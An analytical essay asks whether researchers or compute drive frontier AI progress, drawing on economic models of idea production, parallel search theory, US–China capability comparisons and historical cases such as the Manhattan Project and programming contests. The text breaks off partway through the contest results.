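# Researchers or Compute: What Drives Frontier AI Progress, and What It Implies for Scaling

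## What does it mean to say that researchers, or compute, drive AI progress?

Frontier AI models, the most capable at a given date, come from a handful of companies that employ very well-paid researchers and run very large numbers of computer chips. Analysts disagree about what matters most for progress. Some think the country with the most AI researchers will advance fastest because its people can try more approaches at once. Others think computing power, or "compute", matters more, or that better algorithms do. The answer affects how much a company should spend on chips and whether a government should focus on attracting scientists or controlling hardware.

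The number of researchers in a country does not predict whether it leads. *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, Carnegie Endowment, September 2026) places 41% of elite AI researchers in China and 34% in the United States, yet the strongest models are American. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes one common yardstick, an index that gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. In early December 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, according to 祁's commentary *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why Are American Models Ahead Again?", 2026). The size of that gap depends partly on the test. 祁 notes that the same Kimi model ranked fourth in the world before the index changed in late October. But the American lead is not new. Epoch AI, a research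 group that tracks trends in AI, found that American developers made every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025. China's capability lag, the time it took to match a level of performance the leading country had reached, averaged seven months.

### From researchers and chips to a finished model

Nearly every account of AI progress mentions people, compute and algorithms, but they contribute at different stages, which causes a lot of confusion.

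Analysts count researchers in two ways. Some count the research workforce, which is everyone doing AI research in a country or laboratory, regardless of skill. Others count only elite researchers, whom they identify by some marker. Ma and Yang's marker is a paper accepted at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences.

Compute has three uses. Training compute is the arithmetic used to train one model. Experiment compute is used to test ideas, apart from the final training run. Inference compute is used to run a trained model, whether for customers or for AI agents that help with research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and that the rest went into experiments, broadly defined as training that did not directly shape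 a public product.

Algorithms are the methods: the design of the network, the training procedure and, in most usage, the recipes for preparing data. Unlike people and chips, they are a product of research. Researchers use experiment compute to develop better algorithms, which are then combined with training compute and data to produce a model. So researchers affect the model mostly through the methods they find, while compute is used both to find those methods and to train the model with them.

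Algorithmic progress means improvements in method that give the same performance with less training compute. One simple measure, from Cunningham and colleagues, is the training needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, at predicting text. It fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. A laboratory with three times the training compute of the base year and methods four times as efficient has twelve times the effective compute. To convert better performance into an equivalent amount of compute, researchers use scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and training compute.

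### Elasticities, complements and substitutes

Economists describe the research step with a production function, a formula that relates inputs to output. The output elasticity of an input is the percentage rise in output from a 1% rise in that input, with the other inputs held fixed. If research output is proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power 0.5, the elasticity is 0.5, and doubling their number multiplies output by about 1.4.

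Cunningham and colleagues start from a formula that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

$$\dot{A} = L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, $\dot{A}$ is the rate at which it improves and $L$ is research labour. When the duplication parameter $\lambda$ is below 1, doubling research labour less than doubles the output, for instance because people working in parallel repeat one another's work. A positive $\beta$ means that each further percentage gain gets harder as methods improve. The formula has no term for compute, so anyone who applies it to AI unaltered assumes that only researchers drive progress.

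With compute as an input alongside researchers, it matters how easily one can replace the other. Gas and electric ovens are substitutes because a bakery can make up for fewer of one with more of the other. Bakers and ovens are complements. Extra bakers help at first by loading the ovens faster and spoiling fewer batches, but once the ovens are full, another baker adds almost nothing. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily inputs can replace each other, with values above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements.

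Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model AI research this way, with research compute $K$ and labour $L$ combining into research effort $R$. With equal weights the usual form is

$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

Suppose $\rho = -0.2$, so that $\sigma$ is about 0.83, and hold compute at its present level of 1. As labour grows without limit, $L^{\rho}$ shrinks to zero and $R$ approaches $(1/2)^{-5}$, which is 32. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives this ceiling in an example. There, no number of researchers, however clever, could make software improve more than about 32 times as fast. With $\sigma$ above 1 there is no ceiling. With $\rho = -0.2$, twice the researchers give 1.4 times the research effort and ten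 times give 2.8, still far from the ceiling. Mild complementarity makes little difference when labour doubles, but a large one when it grows a thousandfold.

### The positions

Ma and Yang make the most direct case for people, saying that elite researchers drive advances in AI and that competition in models is therefore "essentially a proxy competition for talent". They mostly assume this rather than test it, since they measure where researchers work and not what those researchers add to models. Some direct evidence comes from a 2023 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which surveyed more than 400 AI researchers. More of them named talent than compute as important to a project's success, and more named it as the limit on which projects they took up. The survey is decent evidence about AI research in general but much weaker evidence about the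 frontier, because the heaviest users of compute worried more about getting enough of it, and frontier developers are extremely heavy users.

A related argument concerns the number of separate teams a country has. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) sees China carrying out parallel search on a large scale, with many teams trying different approaches to the same problem at once. Dozens of Chinese companies build competitive models, and one of them, the food-delivery company Meituan, trained its LongCat 2.0 without Nvidia chips. If one or two fail, others remain, and Gul expects different companies to beat the Americans at different things. But Gul also describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the Chinese successes in the article are mostly in popularity with developers, in cost or in specialities such as video.

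The classic argument for compute is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error. Sutton concludes from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In chess, researchers tried to encode human understanding of the game, but a program built on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Search and learning from self-play had similar success in Go about twenty years later. In a 1970s speech recognition contest, statistical methods that did far more computation beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks displaced hand-designed features. Sutton explains this pattern by arguing that researchers plan as if their compute were fixed, while its falling cost soon gives them vastly more.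 He adds that building in human knowledge helps at first but later holds the system back.

The essay compares kinds of method, not laboratories or countries with different amounts of compute, so it doesn't show that researchers hardly matter, though people often cite it as if it did. Researchers also had to invent the general methods. A fair reading is that researchers should work on ideas that improve with more compute, which makes researchers and compute look more like complements than substitutes.

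*Why America Wins*, a 2025 post by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, applies the argument to countries. It credits the United States with about five times China's AI compute and argues that a larger pool of Chinese talent would not make up the difference by finding better algorithms. Algorithmic ideas spread because companies read each other's papers, probe each other's models and hire each other's staff. Any gap in methods probably favours the United States, which recruits from the whole world. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In the group's model, a talent pool 1,000 times larger, with every worker as good as the best human researchers, speeds up progress only 25-fold. The group wrote that a Chinese talent advantage of two to four times "barely even registers" by comparison.

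This last step doesn't follow. A 25-fold gain from a thousandfold increase implies an average elasticity of about 0.47, and at that rate four times the talent would make research 1.9 times as fast. The true figure could be somewhat lower, because the imagined workers are better as well as more numerous, or higher, because the first extra researchers add the most when inputs are complements. Either way, the effect is large. A fivefold lead in compute might well outweigh it, especially since compute also matters for training, but the argument would then depend on the size of that lead and on how fast ideas leak.

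The group also noted that OpenAI spent six times as much on compute as on labour. This is evidence of each input's importance, since a company that minimises its costs spends on each input in proportion to its output elasticity. But the ratio depends on which costs are counted. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models, which would mean that compute cost at most twice as much as labour.

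*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) goes furthest. Its main model treats experiment compute as the only input to algorithmic progress, whereas Jones's formula uses only researchers. In this model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. A rough calculation that includes researchers gives a drop of about 45% instead of 50%, so on these assumptions including them makes little difference.

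A third view is that algorithmic efficiency drives progress. Epoch AI's best guess, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with a plausible range from twofold to fiftyfold. 祁 attributes China's rapid catch-up partly to efficiency, since companies such as DeepSeek used better architectures and cheaper training to come close to American models with far less compute. Epoch AI cautions that much of the measured gain may come from better data, or from old ideas that help more as training runs grow. Efficiency is also a result of research, so crediting it leaves open whether people or experiments produced it.

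Finally, some economists decline to rank the inputs. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, labour, experiment compute, inference compute, training compute or data can each become the bottleneck, depending on how complementary they are and which is scarce. Researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* similarly thought that waiting for experiments would hold back progress even if AI systems supplied abundant labour, but that better labour could get considerably more out of each experiment. This view seems the most natural starting point. It predicts, for example, that researchers with modest computing needs will complain about a shortage of talent and heavy users about a shortage of chips, which is roughly what CSET found. But it is less informative than the other views until someone estimates $\sigma$, and Cunningham and colleagues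 call the existing attempt by Whitfill and Wu inconclusive.

### Different questions in the same words

Some of the disagreement disappears once the question is specific, because the input that explains most of the past growth may not be the one that would help most now. Suppose that compute and researchers have equal elasticities, and that compute triples each year while the number of researchers doubles. Compute then accounts for about 60% of the growth in research output because it grew faster, but doubling compute would still raise output by the same amount as doubling the number of researchers.

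It also matters whether the claim is about a laboratory or a country, because no country trains a model with all of its chips. The AI Futures Project argued that the compute in a single project matters most, and estimated in 2025 that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced AI compute and DeepSeek barely 1%. By that measure, the dispersal that Gul counts as a Chinese strength is a handicap. Dividing scarce chips among dozens of companies helps them try many ideas but makes it harder to train one very large model.

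Headcount is a poor guide if a few exceptional people produce most of the important ideas. Even NeurIPS authorship, a marker of "elite" researchers, is broad, since the 2025 conference had 25,677 authors. The best few may also choose to work where there is more compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls compute "the biggest factor" in which companies can compete at the frontier, but it also reports that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. If the companies with the most compute also hire the best people, we can't tell from their success which of the two caused it.

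Discovering an idea is also different from catching up with a known one. Epoch AI considers three ways for a laboratory with a tenth of the leaders' compute to compete: innovating faster, copying their methods, or training its own model on the outputs of theirs (distillation). Only faster innovation can put it ahead. Copying can be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation makes up for only part of a tenfold gap in compute. A short capability lag may therefore reflect original research, good copying or access to the leader's models, and it is impossible to tell which from the lag alone. 祁 reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are now working harder to block unauthorised distillation. If they succeed, the lag will become a better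 measure of what Chinese laboratories can do with their own researchers and chips.

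## Why would more people searching in parallel find better ideas, and when does that stop?

Suppose that 100 teams each try a different way of training a better AI model. Most will fail or help only a little, but everyone can then adopt the one that worked best. The case for a large research workforce depends on this, because more people can try more approaches, and the best of many attempts tends to be better than the best of a few. How much better depends on how good the exceptional ideas are and whether anyone has the resources to test them.

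### The best of many draws

A simple model treats each approach as a draw from a probability distribution and counts only the best draw. If the quality of approaches follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the best of 10 is on average about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical approach. The best of 100 is about 2.5 better, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a close approximation for $n$ draws:

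$$E[\text{best of } n] \approx \left(0.2069\,\ln(\ln n) + 0.942\right)^4$$

The double logarithm grows extremely slowly. Going from 100 draws to 200 adds only about 0.24 standard deviations.

Extra draws help much more when the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that a few approaches are vastly better than the rest. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a draw exceeds $x$ falls as $x^{-\alpha}$, so a smaller $\alpha$ means a heavier tail. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, shows that the best of $K$ Pareto draws grows in proportion to $K^{1/\alpha}$. For an exponential distribution, which has a thinner tail, the best draw grows only with the logarithm of $K$.

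| Approaches tried | Normal (standard deviations above average) | Exponential (multiples of average) | Pareto, α = 2 (multiples of average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 8.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 7.5 | 28 |

The chance of finding an improvement is the same in all three cases. Jones proves that after $K$ independent draws, the next one has about a $1/K$ chance of beating the best so far, whatever the distribution, because each draw, including the new one, is equally likely to be the best. The shape of the distribution affects only the size of the improvements.

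The choice of distribution has a large effect on when to stop testing, though. Suppose the average approach is worth 1 and each test costs 0.01. Further testing stops being worthwhile after about 100 tests with the exponential distribution and about 2,000 with the Pareto distribution.

Nobody knows which distribution best describes AI research, but commercial inventions provide some evidence. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) reports that the most profitable tenth of innovations earned between 48% and 93% of total profits across the samples studied, and that payoffs usually come close to a lognormal distribution, which has a much heavier tail than a normal distribution but a thinner one than a Pareto distribution. Profits also depend on marketing and luck, so they are an imperfect guide to how much better one training method is than another. The shape of the distribution also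 depends on the units. If the logarithm of an efficiency gain follows an exponential distribution, the gain itself follows a Pareto distribution. Improvements to AI training often multiply one another, which is a reason to expect a fairly heavy tail when gains are measured in compute saved.

### Trying approaches at once or in turn

Even if many approaches are worth trying, a laboratory with a small staff could try them one after another. The economist Richard Nelson studied the choice between trying approaches in sequence and in parallel at RAND, a research institute that studied the US Air Force's development policies. His 1961 article on the economics of parallel research and development uses the example of a new fighter aircraft, which Scherer retells.

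In Nelson's example, each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. With probability 0.4 it is a good design and needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise it needs another $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the expected cost is $90 million and the expected time is 58 months. With two built at once, the chance that at least one is good rises to 0.64. The second prototype costs $10 million but saves more than that later on average, so the expected cost falls to $88 million and the expected time to 50.8 months. A third cuts the time to about 46 months but raises the cost to about $91 million. If each month of delay costs $1 million, three prototypes are the best choice, and a fourth would cost more than it saves. Nelson concluded that "we should be wary in damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts".

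Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option of building prototypes in series. The Air Force could test one design, abandon it if it is poor and start another. With up to three attempts, this costs $80.4 million on average, less than any of the parallel plans, but takes 65.7 months. On these numbers, the series plan is better if a month of delay costs less than about $0.5 million. So parallel search mostly saves time. Frontier AI companies are in a race, so they should be willing to pay a lot for that, while countries happy to follow a year behind have less reason to.

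Learning also affects the choice. If each failure shows researchers what to try next, it is better to wait for results, but parallel search gains if teams can learn from one another while they work. Nelson's 1959 memorandum, *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, recommends parallel projects most strongly when the advance sought is large, when it is unclear which approach is best, and when prototypes are cheap relative to the whole system. AI research clearly meets the first two conditions, but it is less clear whether it meets the third. One small experiment costs very little compared with a final training run, but experiments together used most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

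### Why steady progress needs more and more researchers

Under the $1/K$ rule, improvements become rarer as a search goes on. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) uses this rule to explain why US research employment could rise sixfold over four decades while patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant. In the model, researchers draw new production techniques at random, and a technique earns a patent only if it beats all earlier ones. The first draw always does, the second does with probability 1/2, and the hundredth does with probability 1/100.

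In an earlier version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994), the rate of breakthroughs equals the number of new draws divided by the total number so far, multiplied by the number of products. Suppose a workforce of constant size keeps searching for a better version of one product. On average, it beats its previous best about 0.7 times in its second year and only about 0.1 times in its eleventh. The workforce has to keep growing to make breakthroughs at a constant rate. For productivity to grow at a steady percentage rate as well, each breakthrough must bring the same percentage gain on average, and Kortum shows that this happens only when the draws come from a Pareto distribution.

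Jones showed that even thin tails can sustain exponential growth if ideas are recipes that combine existing ingredients, because each new ingredient doubles the number of possible recipes to draw from. But this assumes that researchers can evaluate all those recipes. Thirty optional changes to a training procedure make more than a billion combinations, and no laboratory could test more than a tiny fraction of them.

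Jones's better-known idea production function describes the same process without specifying where ideas come from. In one common form it is

$$\dot{A} = \theta L^{\lambda} A^{\varphi}$$

This is the earlier formula with $\varphi$ in place of $1-\beta$ and a constant, $\theta$, that sets the overall scale. $A$ is again the stock of knowledge (for AI, algorithmic efficiency) and $L$ is the number of researchers. Past discoveries make new ones easier if $\varphi$ is positive and harder if it is negative. If the duplication parameter $\lambda$ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the output. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers multiplies output by only 1.41, and ten times as many researchers produce only 3.2 times as much.

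Kortum's model is a special case. If the best idea grows as $K^{1/\alpha}$ and each researcher makes one new draw per period, then $\lambda = 1$ and $\varphi = 1-\alpha$. Doubling the workforce doubles the rate of progress that year but also uses up the easy improvements faster.

A larger workforce therefore gives a country a limited lead, not permanently faster growth. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) derives that when the workforce $L$ grows at a steady rate, the long-run stock of knowledge is proportional to $L^{\lambda/\beta}$. If $\lambda$ equals $\beta$ and two countries are isolated from each other, the one with twice as many researchers ends up with methods that are twice as efficient, and they remain twice as efficient. If efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, as it did for matching GPT-2, that is a lead of about nine months.

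### How much do extra researchers duplicate one another?

Chance duplication alone can push $\lambda$ below 1. Scherer ran an experiment in which each research project was a dart that landed at random on one of 100 possible payoffs, and hitting the same payoff twice added nothing. With 100 throws, about 36 were duplicates. In this setup, doubling from 10 throws to 20 raises the expected number of different payoffs from 9.6 to 18.2, as if $\lambda$ were 0.93. Doubling from 100 to 200 raises it only from 63 to 87, as if $\lambda$ were 0.45. So $\lambda$ probably varies. It should be close to 1 in a new field with few researchers and fall as the field becomes crowded, unless discoveries keep opening up new areas to search.

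$\lambda$ is hard to measure. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) tried several kinds of data. From 1948 to 2014, the number of US researchers and the country's productivity rose so closely together that 67 years of data gave about as much information on $\lambda$ as three independent years would have. The paper couldn't rule out a value of zero, which would mean that researchers made no difference. For computer vision, with the number of published authors as the input, its 90% interval for $\lambda$ ran from 0.29 to 6.0. Doubling the number of researchers would speed up progress by about a fifth at the low end and by a factor of more than 60 at the high end.

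Their best estimate comes from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers keep a daily record of their tests. Here $\lambda$ was about 0.39, so doubling the number of tests raised the rate of progress by about 31%. This suggests diminishing returns to experiments, but it doesn't show what extra researchers would add if the number of tests stayed the same. Erdil and colleagues warn that the developers may have run more tests when the work looked promising, which could bias the estimate in either direction.

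### Different approaches and reliable results

The best-of-$n$ model assumes independent draws, but research teams are rarely independent. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* points out that many possible strategies for solving a scientific problem are public knowledge, as is the problem itself. Researchers who have read the same papers are likely to pick the same strategies.

This herding can greatly reduce the benefit of searching in parallel. If the results of any two approaches have a correlation of 0.5 because all the approaches rely on a shared assumption, the expected best of 100 normal draws falls from 2.5 standard deviations to 1.8, which is what 16 independent draws would give. The expected best of 1,000 such draws matches that of fewer than 60 independent ones. Scherer notes that this kind of correlation arises when a single organisation runs many projects but favours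 certain broad approaches. Having dozens of AI companies is therefore a point in China's favour, provided they don't all take their ideas from the same leading American companies.

Someone also has to recognise which approaches failed. If a test adds random error as large as the real differences between approaches, choosing the highest score among 100, as before, gives an expected quality of 1.8 instead of 2.5. In this example, a good evaluation would be worth more than six times as many attempts. The error might come from a small sample, or from an experiment too small to predict what happens in a large model.

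Results must also reach the people who choose the next experiment. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes an AI agent that carries out machine-learning research on several chips at once. When its parallel attempts did not share results, performance soon levelled off at what a single chip could achieve. It kept improving only when the system selected the best solutions so far and built on them. This suggests that the simple model underestimates a well-coordinated search, because good results can improve later draws. But teams that share everything are more likely to end up working on the same idea. Some mix of separate teams and shared results is probably best, but I know of no formula for the right mix for AI laboratories.

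### A fixed budget for tests

So far, adding a researcher has meant adding a draw. In AI research, however, an idea usually counts for little until someone has tested it, and tests use compute. If the compute budget is $C$ and each test costs $c$, the number of tests is

$$n = \frac{C}{c}$$

A laboratory with 100,000 H100-hours (an H100-hour is one hour on a single Nvidia H100 chip) can run 100 tests of 1,000 hours each, whether it employs 100 people or 1,000. The extra people will have more ideas, but if the laboratory picks 100 ideas at random to test, the expected best is still 2.5 standard deviations above the average.

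Researchers can do much better than picking ideas at random. Suppose 1,000 people propose one idea each, and their shared judgement of an idea has a correlation of 0.5 with its true quality. If the laboratory tests the 100 ideas that look most promising, the expected quality of the best one rises to about 3.1, compared with 3.2 if it tested all 1,000. In this example, moderately good judgement has about the same effect as a sixfold increase in compute. With a correlation of only 0.2, the expected best is about 2.8, equivalent to roughly 250 random tests. More people therefore help by giving the laboratory more ideas to choose from, and how much they help depends on how well researchers can judge ideas before testing them.

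*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this kind of judgement. Human experts and AI models proposed experiments on eight AI research problems, and a separate AI agent wrote the code and ran each experiment. Each attempt could use at most 40 H100-hours. The benchmark measured "taste" by how much compute a participant needed to reach a given score, so a participant who needed half as much had twice the taste. By this measure, the best AI model was 2.3 times as good as the best human attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Better judgement can therefore multiply the value of a compute budget, at least on problems with quick and clear feedback. But the benchmark compares individual researchers, so it doesn't show that adding a second average researcher would double what a team gets from the same compute.

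Jaffe and Sherburn also point out that serial and parallel compute are not interchangeable. A longer run on one chip lets the researcher learn from results over more rounds, while a larger cluster lets the researcher run more experiments in each round. Two laboratories with the same $C/c$ could therefore learn at quite different speeds.

When tests take little compute and time, adding searchers increases the number of tests completed. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) reports an experiment with AI agents and a ten-minute limit on each trial. Ten agents completed 18.15 trials an hour, compared with 2.26 for a single agent, which is about 80% of the ideal tenfold speed-up. We can infer little from results like this about ideas that take thousands of chips and several days to test, because the agents would spend nearly all their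 time waiting.

Researchers can also lower $c$. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024), which studies the online trials that companies use to compare product changes, finds that if extra tests have no cost of their own, firms should test many more ideas and give each a smaller sample. But smaller tests are noisier. Suppose that splitting the same budget among 1,000 tests instead of 100 makes the variance of the random error ten times as large. If that variance was at first 1% of the real variance between ideas, the expected quality of the chosen idea rises from 2.5 to 3.1. If it started at 10%, the expected quality falls slightly, from 2.4 to 2.3. Small tests are more attractive when the distribution of idea quality has a heavier tail, because an exceptional idea stands out even in a noisy test.

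Jones's formula has no term for compute, so it leaves out all of this. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models AI progress with the same formula, acknowledges that experiment compute could be a strong complement to research labour but defers this to later work.

### One country's researchers or the world's?

Even if more researchers produce more ideas, the country that employs them may not be the one that gains, because ideas are nonrival, meaning any number of people can use one at once. Jones warns against applying the model to single countries for this reason. Luxembourg and Singapore have few researchers, but their economies grow because they use discoveries from everywhere. Kortum's model likewise assumes an economy that makes all its own technological advances.

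If every idea were public, $L$ would be the number of researchers in the world. Suppose a country employs 40% of them and doubles its number. The world total rises by 40%, and with $\lambda$ at 0.5, research output rises by 18%. The country may well be better off, but its lead doesn't grow because its rivals get the same 18%.

Suppose instead that every country keeps its ideas secret. Since each independent draw is equally likely to be the best, a country's chance of holding the best idea equals its share of the draws. If each elite researcher made one equally good and equally well-tested attempt, Ma and Yang's count would give China a 41% chance and the United States a 34% chance. China's advantage would be real but small, and it would vary from one problem to the next. It could easily matter less than a difference in how many ideas each country can test.

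The truth lies somewhere between these cases. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* notes that much applied knowledge remains the property of individual laboratories and firms. Frontier AI companies have strong commercial reasons to keep their methods secret. Even a published method can be hard to use without tacit skill, which people acquire by doing the work and struggle to write down. An engineer who has fixed a failing training run on thousands of chips may know things about what to try next time that no paper conveys. So a country needs enough skilled researchers to use foreign ideas, even if it invents few of its own, and it may keep some advantage as long as those people stay.

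That advantage lasts only until rivals find the same idea, hire someone who knows it or work it out from the finished product. A country with one-fifth of its rival's training compute would need methods about 21 months ahead to compensate if efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, a lead of about eight months would be enough. Secrecy and tacit skill could plausibly protect a lead of a few months, but 21 months seems hard to sustain when researchers change employers and a small academic team can come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 in seven months.

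## What do historical cases of parallel search show?

The best-known example of parallel search is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Nelson used it in 1959 to illustrate the case for parallel projects. Four other cases test parts of the theory: German universities that lost scientists or buildings, online programming contests, the computer chip industry and Soviet computing. None is a clean comparison of researchers and compute, but together they provide considerable evidence about when extra searchers help.

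### The Manhattan Project

A bomb needed either uranium-235, which makes up only 0.72% of natural uranium, or plutonium, which had to be made in reactors that did not yet exist. In October 1942 General Leslie Groves, the project's director, asked the scientists how accurately they could estimate how much of either material a bomb would need. They said their estimate was probably right to within a factor of ten. Groves compared himself to a caterer who must be ready for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests.

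*The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) describes how the Manhattan Project's leaders pursued several routes at once because so much was unknown. For uranium, they built an electromagnetic separation plant (Y-12) and a gaseous diffusion plant (K-25). For plutonium, they built reactors and chemical works at Hanford. The Los Alamos laboratory worked mainly on a "gun" that fired one piece of bomb material at another, while a smaller group worked on implosion, in which explosives crush a core of plutonium. James Conant, one of the leaders, had warned in 1942 that the enrichment methods looked equally promising but that one might take six months or a year longer than another, so dropping some early could mean relying on the slowest.

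By the summer of 1944, neither enrichment plant was producing enough uranium for a gun-type bomb, and the first plutonium from a reactor underwent spontaneous fission at five times the rate of earlier samples. If this plutonium were used in the same design, the chain reaction would start too early and the bomb would fizzle, so the project had no workable design for a plutonium bomb.

Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, reorganised the laboratory around implosion in two weeks. Groves also added a third enrichment method, thermal diffusion, which the project had rejected at the start but the physicist Philip Abelson had kept developing for the Navy. A contractor got 90 days to build 21 copies of Abelson's experimental plant. The resulting plant, S-50, enriched uranium only slightly, but the other plants could start from its product. By April 1945 it was clear that the best arrangement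 was to pass uranium from S-50 to K-25 and then to Y-12. The Hiroshima bomb was a uranium gun and the Nagasaki bomb a plutonium implosion device, so both materials and both designs worked.

The best-of-$n$ model counts only the best attempt, so it misses the benefit of combining attempts. Thermal diffusion was among the least promising methods, yet Lenfle thinks that combining it with the others very probably saved the uranium route. The combination worked because all three processes made the same substance at different levels of enrichment, so each could feed the next. An AI laboratory can also combine several moderately good ideas, but two changes to a training procedure, unlike the enrichment plants, may interfere with each other.

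The project cost about $2 billion at the time, most of it for the production plants. Each route needed its own plant, although S-50 used K-25's power station. If the government could have afforded only one plant, extra physicists with more ideas for enriching uranium would have made little difference. So the project supports parallel search by people with almost unlimited resources for testing, which is as much an argument for compute as for researchers.

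The Manhattan Project is also a single case, and a famous one because it succeeded. In hindsight, one material would have been enough. The implosion device passed its test on 16 July 1945 and the uranium bomb was ready about three weeks later, so pursuing both routes produced the first bomb only slightly sooner. Pursuing both was still sensible, since nobody could have known in 1942 which route would fail. The benefit was insurance, and a country that isn't at war might reasonably decline to pay that much for it.

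### German departments that lost scientists or buildings

From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scholars from German universities, and Allied bombing later destroyed many university buildings. Some departments lost many more scholars or buildings than others, for reasons that had little to do with how well their research was going. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) used this variation to estimate separately what people and physical capital contribute to research.

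Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, while losing 10% of its physical capital reduced output by 0.05. The effect of the bombing faded, but departments that had lost scientists were still producing less in the long run. Losing star scientists was especially damaging, so these results are better evidence for the importance of elite researchers than for the importance of having many researchers.

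This is probably the best historical evidence that people matter more than equipment, but I don't think it transfers well to AI, because buildings are a poor stand-in for compute. A mathematician who loses an office can work at home, and a chemist may be able to borrow a bench, but an AI researcher without chips can't test anything large. Universities could also rebuild after the war much more easily than they could replace the scientists who had left. The lack of a lasting effect from the bombing therefore reflects how easily universities could replace buildings as much as how useful the buildings were.

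Specialised equipment is a closer comparison. Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (2021) describes a study of explosions, fires and floods at research institutions. Scientists who lost specialised physical capital suffered a substantial and persistent fall in output. It seems to matter whether a particular line of research depended on the lost equipment.

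The size of the loss matters too. A bakery that loses one oven in ten can change its schedule and sell nearly as much bread, but not if it loses four in five. Waldinger's figures are for a 10% loss, and if researchers and equipment are complements, each further loss of equipment does more damage than the last. The AI Futures Project put US compute at about five times China's, and we can learn little about a gap of that size from the effects of a 10% loss.

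### Programming contests

Contests run by the software company TopCoder come closer to a direct test of adding searchers. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) studied 9,661 of these contests, covering 645 problems between 2001 and 2007. Competitors had 75 minutes to write programs for three problems. An automatic test suite checked the results, and faster correct answers earned more points.

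TopCoder divided the entrants, often several hundred, into virtual rooms of at most 20 people. Everyone worked on the same problems but competed mainly against others in the same room. Rooms varied in size because the number of entrants rarely divided evenly and some people who signed up didn't appear. This variation was close to random, so Boudreau and colleagues could compare rooms of different sizes on the same problem, adjusting for the competitors' skill ratings.

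Adding a rival to a contest should have two opposing effects. It lowers everyone else's chance of winning, which may discourage effort, but it also adds another attempt at the problem, which should raise the best score. The second effect should be stronger when nobody knows the right approach. About half of the contest problems studied belonged to a single area, such as simple mathematics, and had fairly standard solutions. In one, contestants had to work out how many playing cards it takes to build a bridge of a given length over the edge of a table, and 82% of the submitted answers were correct. Other problems combined several areas, such as one about basketball strategy that mixed geometry, graph theory and mathematics. Only 47 of the 338 people who opened that problem solved it.

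| Change in points for each extra rival | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| All problems | −4.6 | −0.9 |
| Problems in one area | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Problems combining several areas | −2.3 | +2.2 |

The average score was about 283, so going from 15 competitors to 20 lowered it by roughly 8%. Adding competitors also lowered the best score on routine problems, but raised it slightly on less predictable ones, where the average still fell.

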